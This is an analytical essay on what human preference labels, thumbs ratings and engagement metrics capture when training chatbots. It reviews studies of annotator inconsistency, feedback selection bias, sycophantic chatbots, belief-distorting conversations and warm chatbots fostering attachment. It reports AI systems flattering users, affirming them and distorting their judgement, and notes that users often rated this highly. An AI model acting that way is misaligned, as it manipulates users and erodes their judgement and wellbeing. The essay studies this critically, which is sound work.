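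The result for flattery may not apply to people who are being flattered. Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges read replies to opinions the researchers had generated, so any praise was for someone else. Lambert mentions the question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Using a different judge could reduce the reward for flattery, but that judge would know less about how much the prompt's writer enjoyed the answer.

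Even a clear bias towards some feature wouldn't show that annotators "want" it. An annotator might choose a longer answer because long answers are usually more complete, which is still a judgement of quality, though one that relies on a shortcut. She might choose a warm answer because it is more pleasant to read, which would be closer to "liking". The evidence on surface features therefore weakens the claim that labels are pure judgements of quality, but it doesn't support the claim that they measure "wanting".

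### What the developer needs the annotator for

Whether it matters that a label reflects judgement or enjoyment depends on why the developer collects it. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to assess. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning their decision counts because they represent the public, not because it is correct.

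Coyne's account doesn't mention "wanting" and "liking", but each role calls for a particular construct:

| Role | What the label should reflect | Example from Coyne |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Considered judgement by the developer's standard | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral |
| Evidence about facts | Considered judgement of what is true | Whether a medication dose is correct |
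| Evidence about a community | What people in that community think or feel | Whether repeating offensive song lyrics is offensive |
| Authority | Annotators' own considered judgement of what the system should do | Whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won an election |

An annotator's enjoyment of an answer is irrelevant to whether the dose it gives is correct. It is relevant when the developer wants to know what users would enjoy, because the annotator's reaction is then a sample of users' reactions. In that case the developer should choose annotators who resemble the users and ask them what they enjoyed rather than which answer is more helpful.

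"Wanting" could matter to a developer whose goal is engagement. The Meta team that trained AI characters asked annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were. An annotator could base her ranking on the pull she felt or on what she predicted would keep other people chatting. If she ranked by prediction, her label is a considered judgement about other people's "wanting".

An annotator's role also affects whom a developer should hire and how to check their work. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This makes sense if annotators are there to extend the researchers' judgement, but it would defeat the purpose of hiring them to represent the public. In 2022, Anthropic instead mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and it didn't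 select them by how often they agreed on those labels. Coyne classes this as a way of gathering evidence.

Many instructions don't make the annotator's role clear. OpenAI told its annotators to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne argues that annotators will then differ in which of these they apply, and that this may partly explain why they so often disagree.

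Annotators may also interpret "helpful" differently even when they know whose standard to apply. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating questions won't reveal this. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answers each time and look reliable. To find out what she means by the word, researchers would have to interview her or compare how different groups respond to many items.

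### Answers without an opinion behind them

An annotator may not have a view about the two answers she is comparing. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many of the answers seemed to be non-attitudes, with no opinion behind them. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, these answers change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Knowledgeable people also give non-attitudes on questions they haven't thought about before.

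Annotators have similar reasons to answer, since answering is their job. Developers can let them declare a tie, as the audit with reference answers did. But Aya instructed annotators to use ties sparingly, and standard training on comparisons discards ties. Annotators may also declare a tie because they overlooked a real difference. This could explain why, when experts compared the aesthetic quality of pairs in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), those who declared more ties agreed less with the group.

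In other cases, an annotator's preference is constructed, meaning that she forms it only when asked. People choose differently depending on whether they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same. One explanation is that people hold many relevant considerations and answer from whichever come to mind. A cautious reply to a distressed user might seem responsible if the annotator has just been thinking about safety, and cold if she has been thinking about kindness. Both reactions are sincere, and the developer can learn something about her values from each, but neither is a settled preference.

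### Choosing and scoring

If people construct preferences on the spot, the way they answer could change the result. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated preference reversals, in which people may choose A over B but give B the higher number when they value each separately.

Bansal and colleagues looked for the same pattern in judgements of chatbot answers. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for single answers and, separately, choices between pairs of those answers. They then checked whether people chose the answer with the higher score. In 500 comparisons, the two methods gave different results 59% of the time.

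Reversals were less common than that figure suggests. In 45% of the comparisons, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14%. Ties were common partly because a seven-point scale is coarse, and two answers that both deserve about a 6 may still differ enough for someone to prefer one. But reversals were still frequent when both methods produced a winner, making up about a third of those comparisons.

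Some of this inconsistency may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, counting a tie against a winner as half a match, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, scores and choices agreed about 63% of the time. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that switching from choosing to scoring made little more difference than switching to another annotator. The inconsistent pairs were also closer in quality than the consistent ones.

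Whether people compared answers or scored them separately seemed to matter in some cases. In one, people choosing between two answers preferred a dense one because the other seemed dull. People who scored the answers separately marked the dense one down heavily because it was dense and didn't follow the instructions. Seeing the answers side by side may have made dullness more noticeable, while scoring them separately may have focused people on the task.

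Scores also depend on how each person uses the scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5. One expert gave the lowest or highest score only 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. One expert's 3 could therefore mean the same as another's 4. The experts agreed more when they compared items in pairs, since a strict judge and a generous one can still prefer the same item.

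Comparisons can also detect quality better than scores. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had a language model complete 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers either compared two versions or scored each one against a detailed checklist. The average correlation with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for checklist scores. The gap was smaller for single judgements. Lawyers favoured the version meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, and gave it the higher checklist score 54.2% of the time.

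The lawyers may have noticed strengths that the checklists left out, such as persuasiveness. But Yang and colleagues note that even judges who agree with one another may be relying on surface cues only loosely related to quality. The experiment therefore supports using comparisons to detect quality, but it doesn't show exactly what the lawyers responded to.

Unlike a score, a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good. Lambert notes that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong, as when an annotator has to choose between two bad answers about tax.

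### How consistent annotators are

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether individual annotators respond similarly to similar material. They used two datasets of scores from 0 to 100: PRISM, in which people rate chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a user's request is. They used a language model to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of how much a person's scores usually shifted.

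By this standard, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Some were extreme. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of much the same request.

The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator had given inconsistent scores to exactly the same prompt and answer. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, mostly because the content gave people little reason to have an opinion. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four more looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one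 like a real opinion that wasn't yet settled.

These proportions cover only inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what a person could reasonably have an opinion about. An annotator who rates a greeting relative to the answers she has just read might give it different scores without being confused.

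Ghafouri and colleagues divided PluriHarms annotators at the median level of inconsistency, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher on average. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. They conclude that inconsistency pushes verdicts towards leniency, so it doesn't average out as random noise would.

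The 13-point figure is the gap between the two groups' average ratings, though the paper's summary describes it as the shift in average ratings after filtering. If both groups supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The link between consistency and leniency may come partly from the scale. Someone who scores almost every request between 90 and 100 can't differ from herself by 15 points, so she will look consistent whether or not she has thought about her answers. Removing annotators at random would also flip some verdicts, especially where the vote was close.

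Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which is evidence against inattention as an explanation. They also found that annotators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits did not predict who would be inconsistent, so it is hard for a developer to avoid the problem by hiring different people.

These results show that people's scores can be unstable, but not how often the same people would reverse a choice between two answers. Comparisons may be more stable because they avoid differences in how people use a scale. The PluriHarms annotators rated users' requests, whereas RLHF mostly relies on judgements of a chatbot's replies.

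### Whether unstable answers are still useful

Annotators' choices are probably valid in many cases where one answer is clearly better, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. If one answer gives the correct tax rate and the other doesn't, a competent annotator can choose between them without a settled view of what helpfulness means.

Even unstable choices can carry information. In a random utility model, such as the Bradley-Terry model, each answer has an average value to the annotator plus a part that varies from one occasion to the next. She picks whichever answer has the higher value at that moment. If she picks A on 75% of occasions, she has a real but weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model represents as a score gap of about 1.1. Her occasional choices of B help determine the size of that gap, so they are not a reason to discard the measurement. Ghafouri and colleagues agree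 that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences.

One objection to inferring preferences from comparisons is that a weak preference can look the same as no preference, or as a consistent response to something irrelevant. Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B. Forty have a real preference, and 36 of them prefer A. The other 60 have no opinion. If those 60 choose at random, about 30 will pick A, so A wins by 66 to 34. The developer gets the right winner but underestimates the share of people with an opinion who prefer it. If the 60 tend to choose the longer answer instead, and B is longer, perhaps only 12 of them will pick A. B then wins by 52 to 48, although nine out of ten people with an opinion prefer A.

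More elaborate models could correct for individual annotators' habits or the effect of length, but only for influences the developer has thought to record. The developer must also decide which influences count as mistakes, since a preference for shorter answers might be a careless habit in one annotator and a considered view about good writing in another.

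## What users' own ratings capture, at once and after a month

Unlike an annotator, a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is rating an answer to her own question. She wanted the answer and has just read it, and any flattery in it is meant for her, so her rating could be a report of how much she liked it. Such a report is the closest available measure of experienced utility. But nobody tells her to rate by enjoyment. A thumbs-up for an answer about her tax return could mean that it was pleasant to read, looked correct, or helped her finish the form.

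Users also differ in what they think the thumbs are for. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes tests in which participants imagined various problems with a chatbot's response and looked for a way to report them. They readily used the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant responses. When the response seemed harmful, some skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for a reporting option, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. Others wanted to tell the chatbot itself. Thumbs data may therefore miss some of the worst responses even when users notice that something is wrong. More detailed scales have problems too. Participants weren't sure what a five-star rating would apply to, and one complained of "too many shades of gray".

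### Who bothers to rate

Users rarely rate their conversations with AI systems. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks. They used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons in about 120 of roughly 6,300 conversations, or 2%. Users seldom praise a chatbot in words either. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, because satisfied users often just leave. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that positive feedback was rare, and that users often gave negative feedback later in a conversation.

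This wouldn't matter much if the few who rate were typical. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that they aren't, because people mostly rate when something delights them or, more often, when something goes wrong. A little arithmetic shows how much this can distort the results. Let q be the share of chats that satisfy the user, a the share of satisfied users who click thumbs-up, and b the share of dissatisfied users who click thumbs-down. Then

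thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down = q/(1 − q) × a/b.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 chats satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users rate, the developer receives 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Only 29% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of the chats satisfied the user. A chatbot that satisfied only 29% of its users would get the same share of positive ratings if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate. The developer can't distinguish these two cases from the ratings alone.

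Morandi and Viswanathan tested a statistical correction for this problem by simulating sparse feedback on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The simple average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. The correction reduced the error to 4 to 13 points, but only when they supplied rough information about how readily users rate. Without it, the versions they tested were still wrong by 22 to 33 points. They also cite a commercial system with 34% positive ratings and an estimated true quality of 83%, though that estimate comes from their own earlier filing.

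A developer who only wants to compare two versions has an easier task. If a/b is the same for both, the version that satisfies more people also gets the higher share of thumbs-up. But a version can change who rates. Suppose a second version satisfies only 700 users in 1,000, but its friendly tone makes satisfied users three times as likely to click. It gets 21 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, or 41% positive, compared with 29% for the better version.

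### Rating before and after the consequences

Someone who rates an answer as soon as she reads it can't take into account what happens when she acts on it. An Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), shows why this matters. The researchers looked for conversations in which the company's chatbot, Claude, might disempower users by leading them to believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these effects. They also looked for signs that the effects had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

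Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers had Claude classify over 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the thumbs-up rate in each category with the rate across all rated conversations.

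| What the chatbot might distort | Example | Ratings when there was moderate or severe potential | Ratings when there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a user's theory that colleagues are spying on her | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | The chatbot declares a user's partner toxic, and the user accepts the verdict | Above average | Well below average |
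| Actions | The chatbot writes a user's messages to a former partner, and the user sends them unchanged | Above average | Well below average |

Timing could explain the last two rows. A user who receives a confident, ready-made message for her former partner is pleased with it. If she sends it and it goes badly, she regrets it, and any rating she gives then will be low. Some users returned to the conversation to write that they had "regretted it instantly" or that "it wasn't me". Users who had come to believe a false theory had no such moment when they discovered the mistake, and most still believed it.

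But the method partly guarantees this pattern. The researchers identified harmful actions and value judgements largely through expressions of regret, and people who express regret tend to give low ratings. Similarly, the signs that a user had adopted a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which are compliments to the chatbot. A user who sent a message, regretted it and never came back to mention it would count only as a potential case. So the low ratings show that some users are unhappy after things go wrong, but not how often a good first rating is followed by a bad outcome. The number of cases may also be small, since the researchers found no signs of distorted value judgements in the 1.5 million unselected conversations.

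The result for potential is less circular, since the classification doesn't depend on how the user reacted afterwards. It held across topics, so it can't be explained just by people rating conversations about relationships more generously than those about software. Self-selection could still explain part of it, because people who feel a chatbot has understood their troubles may be especially likely to click thumbs-up. These conversations would then get high ratings even if users in general liked them no better. Sharma and colleagues also point out that each rating covers a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

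An interaction with the potential for harm may not cause any. Someone who asks for a ready-made message and gets a good one has reason to be pleased. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to hand over some decisions, in which case users would still approve on reflection. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people again later.

### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

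Experiments can remove self-selection by asking every participant for a rating. Cheng, Lee and colleagues did this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). Each experiment compared a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed what the participant had done in a conflict with someone else, with one that disapproved of it.

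In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that someone had posted on Reddit. Reddit readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either a reply that affirmed their behaviour or one that agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to an earlier preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

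After the live chats, participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot differed from the others as follows:

| Question | Difference in points | Difference in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| How good were the responses? | +0.46 | +9% |
| How likely are you to use this chatbot for similar questions? | +0.61 | +13% |
| How right were you in the conflict? | +1.03 | +25% |
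| How willing are you to apologise, make amends or change? | −0.49 | −10% |

The imagined disputes produced the same pattern, with larger effects on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of those with the disapproving chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the sycophantic one. Giving the replies a warmer, more human style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the effects seem to come from the agreement itself.

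Cheng and colleagues asked participants about quality, not enjoyment. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many of them probably meant their rating as a considered judgement. If so, the chatbot's flattery influenced their judgement as well as their enjoyment. Someone who becomes surer that she was right will also think better of the advice that told her so. A developer couldn't fix this just by asking users to rate quality, since these participants were already doing that.

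The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. People may have rated the sycophantic chatbot higher because it agreed with them, or the other one lower because it condemned them. This matters most in the live chats, where nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants had presumably behaved well and had good reason to give a low rating to a chatbot that treated their actions as unjustified. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

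The experiments also measured only intentions, not whether participants apologised or used the chatbot again. An intention to return is a conscious desire, which may not match the cue-triggered pull that Berridge calls "wanting". Still, the results show that people can give higher ratings, straight after a chat, to the chatbot that leaves them less willing to repair a relationship. Developers have trained models on such ratings, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

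### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

A single conversation can't show whether people keep liking what they liked at first. Kirk and colleagues therefore recruited 2,028 British adults, representative of the population by age, gender and race, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the final one.

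Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with users. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another such list, called a steering vector. Adding it to the model's numbers makes the model seek a relationship, and subtracting it makes the model avoid one. They applied the vector to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The chatbot was formal and cold at the negative strengths and warm at the positive ones, where it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and told users about itself. The researchers separately randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

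This table compares the average for the two warm versions with the average for the two cold ones. Differences are in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Outcome | What participants reported or did | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | From "boring" to "engaging", after each chat | +7.4 |
| Likeability | From "dislike" to "like", after each chat | +5.4 |
| Helpfulness | From "unhelpful" to "helpful", after each chat | +0.2, not significant |
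| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected and understood, each week | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance | Wishing to talk between sessions and acting on advice, each week | +2.7 |
| Future companionship | Likelihood of seeking companionship from AI, at the end | +5.8 |
| Saying goodbye | Choosing to spend extra time on a farewell | No significant difference |

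Engagingness, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was as warm as their chatbot at a strength of about 0.3.

Participants seemed able to separate how much they liked a chatbot from how useful they found it. They rated the warm versions as more engaging from the start but no more helpful, and this judgement remained stable throughout the month. A developer who asked only about helpfulness would have missed that people enjoyed some chatbots more than others.

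The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 points after the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the 19 sessions after the first. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or between 3 and 4 points over the same period. So slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time.

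Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single conversations overestimate how much people will like warm chatbots in the long run. Their data support this for engagingness, but users still rated the warm versions as more engaging at the end. A developer choosing between warm and cold on this measure would therefore have made the same choice on the first day and the last. The timing would matter more if the developer had to weigh a small gain in engagingness against a drawback, because the gain would look almost three times as large on the first day as on the last.

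### Attachment and wellbeing after a month

While the appeal of the warm chatbots declined, signs of attachment to them grew. Separation distress, or sadness about the chats ending, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average across all versions, and somewhat faster for the warmer ones. Participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. Kirk and colleagues find this combination worrying. In a good friendship or marriage, novelty also fades while attachment grows, but the two people usually come to understand each other better.

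The researchers also ran a second trial with 1,506 other people, who talked to the chatbot in one session and answered a follow-up survey after a month without it. A warm chatbot had no significant effect on the desire for AI companionship there. The researchers take this as a sign that repeated exposure matters, but they did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other. The four-week group also answered on the day of their last chat rather than a month later, so a single chat might have had an effect that faded before the follow-up survey.

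Four weeks with a warm chatbot brought no measurable gain in wellbeing over four weeks with a cold one. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into two scores. For emotional health, the difference between warm and cold was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. For social health it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These narrow intervals make more than a small average benefit or harm unlikely, at least over a month. The comparison doesn't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one.

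On the day itself, however, participants' mood was about 2.5 points better after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit also shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters initially found their chats more engaging than those who discussed politics did, but ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. So ratings and mood straight after a chat can favour a version or a topic that does not improve wellbeing a few weeks later.

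### People who "want" more and like less

Averages can hide people whose feelings change in different directions. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated two trends for each participant, one in liking (likeability and engagingness combined) and one in separation distress (their measure of "wanting"). They then sorted participants by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
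|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

For most people, distress and liking changed in the same direction. Kirk and colleagues consider the 23.0% whose distress rose while their liking fell to be at risk of dependency. A user who opens a chatbot app every evening but enjoys it less each week might well be in this group.

To express how much a warm chatbot adds to this risk, they borrow a measure from medicine, the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

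number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it).

The number for warm versus cold chatbots was 23, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. If 21% of people with a cold chatbot fall into the group, for example, about 25% of people with a warm one do. The number was also 23 for discussing personal matters instead of politics. It was 11, or about 9 percentage points, for people who had a warm chatbot and discussed personal matters, compared with people who had a cold one and discussed politics. "Harm" here means only belonging to the group, and the researchers did not show that its members were worse off.

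### Do these results show "wanting" without "liking"?

Kirk and colleagues interpret their findings as an early sign of the split between "wanting" and "liking" that researchers describe in addiction. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Over the month, people liked warm chatbots less.
2. Over the same month, they "wanted" them more.
3. Therefore "wanting" and "liking" came apart.

The evidence for the first premise is good, though the fall was small. The novelty may simply have worn off. A joke or a friendly remark from a chatbot is more entertaining in the first week than in the fourth, and the cold versions had less of this novelty to lose. Kirk and colleagues call the decline habituation. Helpfulness ratings didn't fall in the same way, so it's unlikely that participants had just grown tired of the study and were marking everything down.

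The second premise is weaker because of how the researchers measured "wanting". For separation distress, they used only how far people agreed with the statement that they felt sad their conversations were finished for the week. Sadness at the end of something is often a sign of having enjoyed it, and it doesn't require an urge to go back. The items on reliance and future companionship come closer to desire, but they measure what people consciously wish for or expect to do. As in studies of food, people may answer partly by predicting how pleasant the next experience will be. Kirk and colleagues define "wanting" broadly, as a desire to seek or continue an experience, and their questions fit that definition better than they fit incentive salience.

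The increase in distress also came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Suppose a participant's sadness score was 40 in each of the first three weeks and 48 in the last. The best-fitting straight line rises by 2.4 points a week, so the trend counts as upward even though the score didn't change until the last week. Anyone who felt a little sorry that the study was over would also show an upward trend.

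The four groups don't provide much independent evidence of a split either. About 41% of participants liked the chatbot less over time, and about 68% became sadder about their chats ending. If the two trends were unrelated, 28% of participants (0.41 × 0.68) would have shown both, but only 23% did. Liking and distress therefore moved together more often than chance would predict, as one would expect if they were mostly parts of the same attachment. Some of the 23% may still have been developing a dependency, but sorting people by the direction of their trends can't distinguish them from people with two small, unrelated changes.

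The difference between warm and cold chatbots has a similar problem. Ratings of warm chatbots tended to fall while ratings of cold ones tended to rise, so more people with warm chatbots would come to like them less, whatever happened to their distress. That alone could put more of them in the dependency group. The test was also one-sided, meaning it could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Its p-value of 0.025 would be about 0.05 in a two-sided test, right at the usual threshold. The comparison that combined warmth with personal topics had a p-value of 0.002, so it would still be significant in a two-sided test.

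Behaviour would be more convincing evidence than questionnaires, and the researchers included one behavioural test. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Participants received a fixed payment, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Of all participants, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than the rest (65.6 points against 35.9). But people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. Farewells were common with both the moderately warm version and the coldest. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about the chatbot afterwards. People may say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity as well as attachment.

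Participants in the four-week trial were about twice as likely to say goodbye as those who chatted for only one session. This fits the idea that attachment builds up, but again the researchers had not assigned people to the two trials at random. The rest of the participants' behaviour is weak evidence of motivation, because they were paid to follow an agreed schedule and could not show that they "wanted" the chatbot by opening it more often than they had to.

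Even if the measures of "wanting" were perfect, the results would need careful interpretation. At the end of the month, people with warm chatbots reported more desire for AI companionship than people with cold ones, but they also still found their chatbot more engaging, and it is normal to want more of what one likes more. The trial shows that the extra liking shrank while signs of attachment persisted or grew. This is a useful warning for anyone who relies on first impressions, but a person can stay attached to a chatbot through ordinary conscious desire, without a sensitised response to cues.

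It is also hard to tell which feature of the chatbot people became attached to, because steering the model towards warmth also made it more sycophantic. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of strengths. Participants may have responded partly to the chatbot agreeing with them, as people did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

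### What would count as incentive salience

Incentive salience peaks briefly after a cue, so researchers would need to observe what chatbot users choose to do just after a cue, and ask them separately how much they expect to enjoy the next chat.

An experiment could start where Kirk and colleagues' trial ended. After a month with a warm or cold chatbot, participants would keep access to it with no schedule and no payment. At random times, their phones would play either the sound that had always announced the chatbot's messages or an unfamiliar one. Participants would regularly predict how pleasant a chat would be and rate how pleasant it was during the chat.

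Suppose both groups expect a chat to feel like a 50 out of 100, and it does. Without the familiar sound, 10% of each group open the chatbot in any ten minutes. After the sound, 40% of the group with the warm chatbot open it, compared with 20% of the group with the cold one, and within half an hour both groups are back to 10%. Expected pleasure couldn't explain the difference, since both groups expect the same. A general desire for company couldn't easily explain it either, because that wouldn't come and go with a sound. People would be behaving like the rats that worked harder for sugar only while they heard the cue.

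Habit would remain a possible explanation. The researchers could test this by moving the chatbot to a different device, so that the practised movement no longer opened it. People acting only from habit should then fail to open it or go to the wrong place. If the sound still made people go and find the chatbot, and put more effort into reaching it than their own forecasts seemed to justify, incentive salience would be the better explanation.

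## What engagement data capture

Engagement data, such as session length and return visits, cover the many users who never rate a response. They come closest to measuring decision utility, because someone who keeps chatting is choosing the chat over other activities.

Developers often treat engagement data as a sign of quality. *Sports Agent* (2026) compares two versions of a chatbot for sports data, the old one observed in July and the new one in October. Users of the new version asked 1.36 times as many questions each, and the share who returned exactly seven days after their first visit was 2.39 times as high. The chatbot may well have improved, but interest in sport also changes with the season, which could explain some of the difference.

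Others read engagement as a measure of "wanting". *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience* makes the best case for this. It argues that "wanting" depends on a more robust brain circuit than "liking", and so should have a clearer effect on how often and how intensely people do something. The researchers trained a neural network on more than three million records of people playing video games to predict how long and how intensely they would play next. The network's internal state behaved in some respects as "wanting" should. But enjoyment, habit and free time also predict how much someone will play, so accurate predictions don't show that the network learned to represent "wanting" rather than one of these.

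### Chats of the same length

Suppose a developer's log contains two chats from the same user. In each, she sent 14 messages over 40 minutes, and each time she came back the next day.

In one chat, a user wrote a short story with a chatbot. She enjoyed it, kept asking for another scene, and returned because she wanted to know how the story ended. In another, she asked which expenses she could deduct from her tax. The chatbot misunderstood, she rephrased the question, it described the wrong form, and she gave up. She returned because the deadline was a day closer. If the developer trains the chatbot to produce long chats and return visits, the two chats count equally as successes.

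A developer who read the transcripts could easily tell these two apart, because the second is full of corrections. A transcript would help less with a third chat, because it would look like a pleasant conversation. She meant to ask one question before bed, but the chatbot ended each reply with a question, she answered every time, and at midnight she wished she had stopped half an hour earlier.

Short chats are just as ambiguous. Someone who leaves after one reply may have got what they needed or decided that the chatbot was useless.

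### A model of impulse and deliberation

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model cases like the third chat in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They use the analogy of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will take it away. In their model, the platform, like the host, aims only to make people happy, but it can still fail because it observes what people consume and not what they get out of it.

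The model describes a person going through a series of items, such as posts or videos. An item could equally be a chatbot's reply. The person has an impulsive side, system 1, and a deliberating side, system 2, and a visit works as follows:

1. System 2 estimates what the whole visit will be worth, including any time she will spend there on impulse. She visits only if the total is positive.
2. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p. If it does, she goes on to the next item automatically.
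3. If it doesn't, system 2 decides. She continues if system 2 is still interested and leaves if it isn't.
4. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it.

An item is worth v on average while system 2 is interested, and it takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

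A visit therefore has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. System 1 then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs her W. Adding the phases together gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected utility is negative, she stays away and both figures are zero.

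Suppose that v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that system 2 stays interested for ten items on average. The developer then makes the content more moreish without changing anything else:

| Moreishness (p) | Expected length of a visit, in items | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

A developer who sees only the length of visits would think the product was improving, until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting an account are often the heaviest users. They also prove that, when only moreishness changes, the level that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit.

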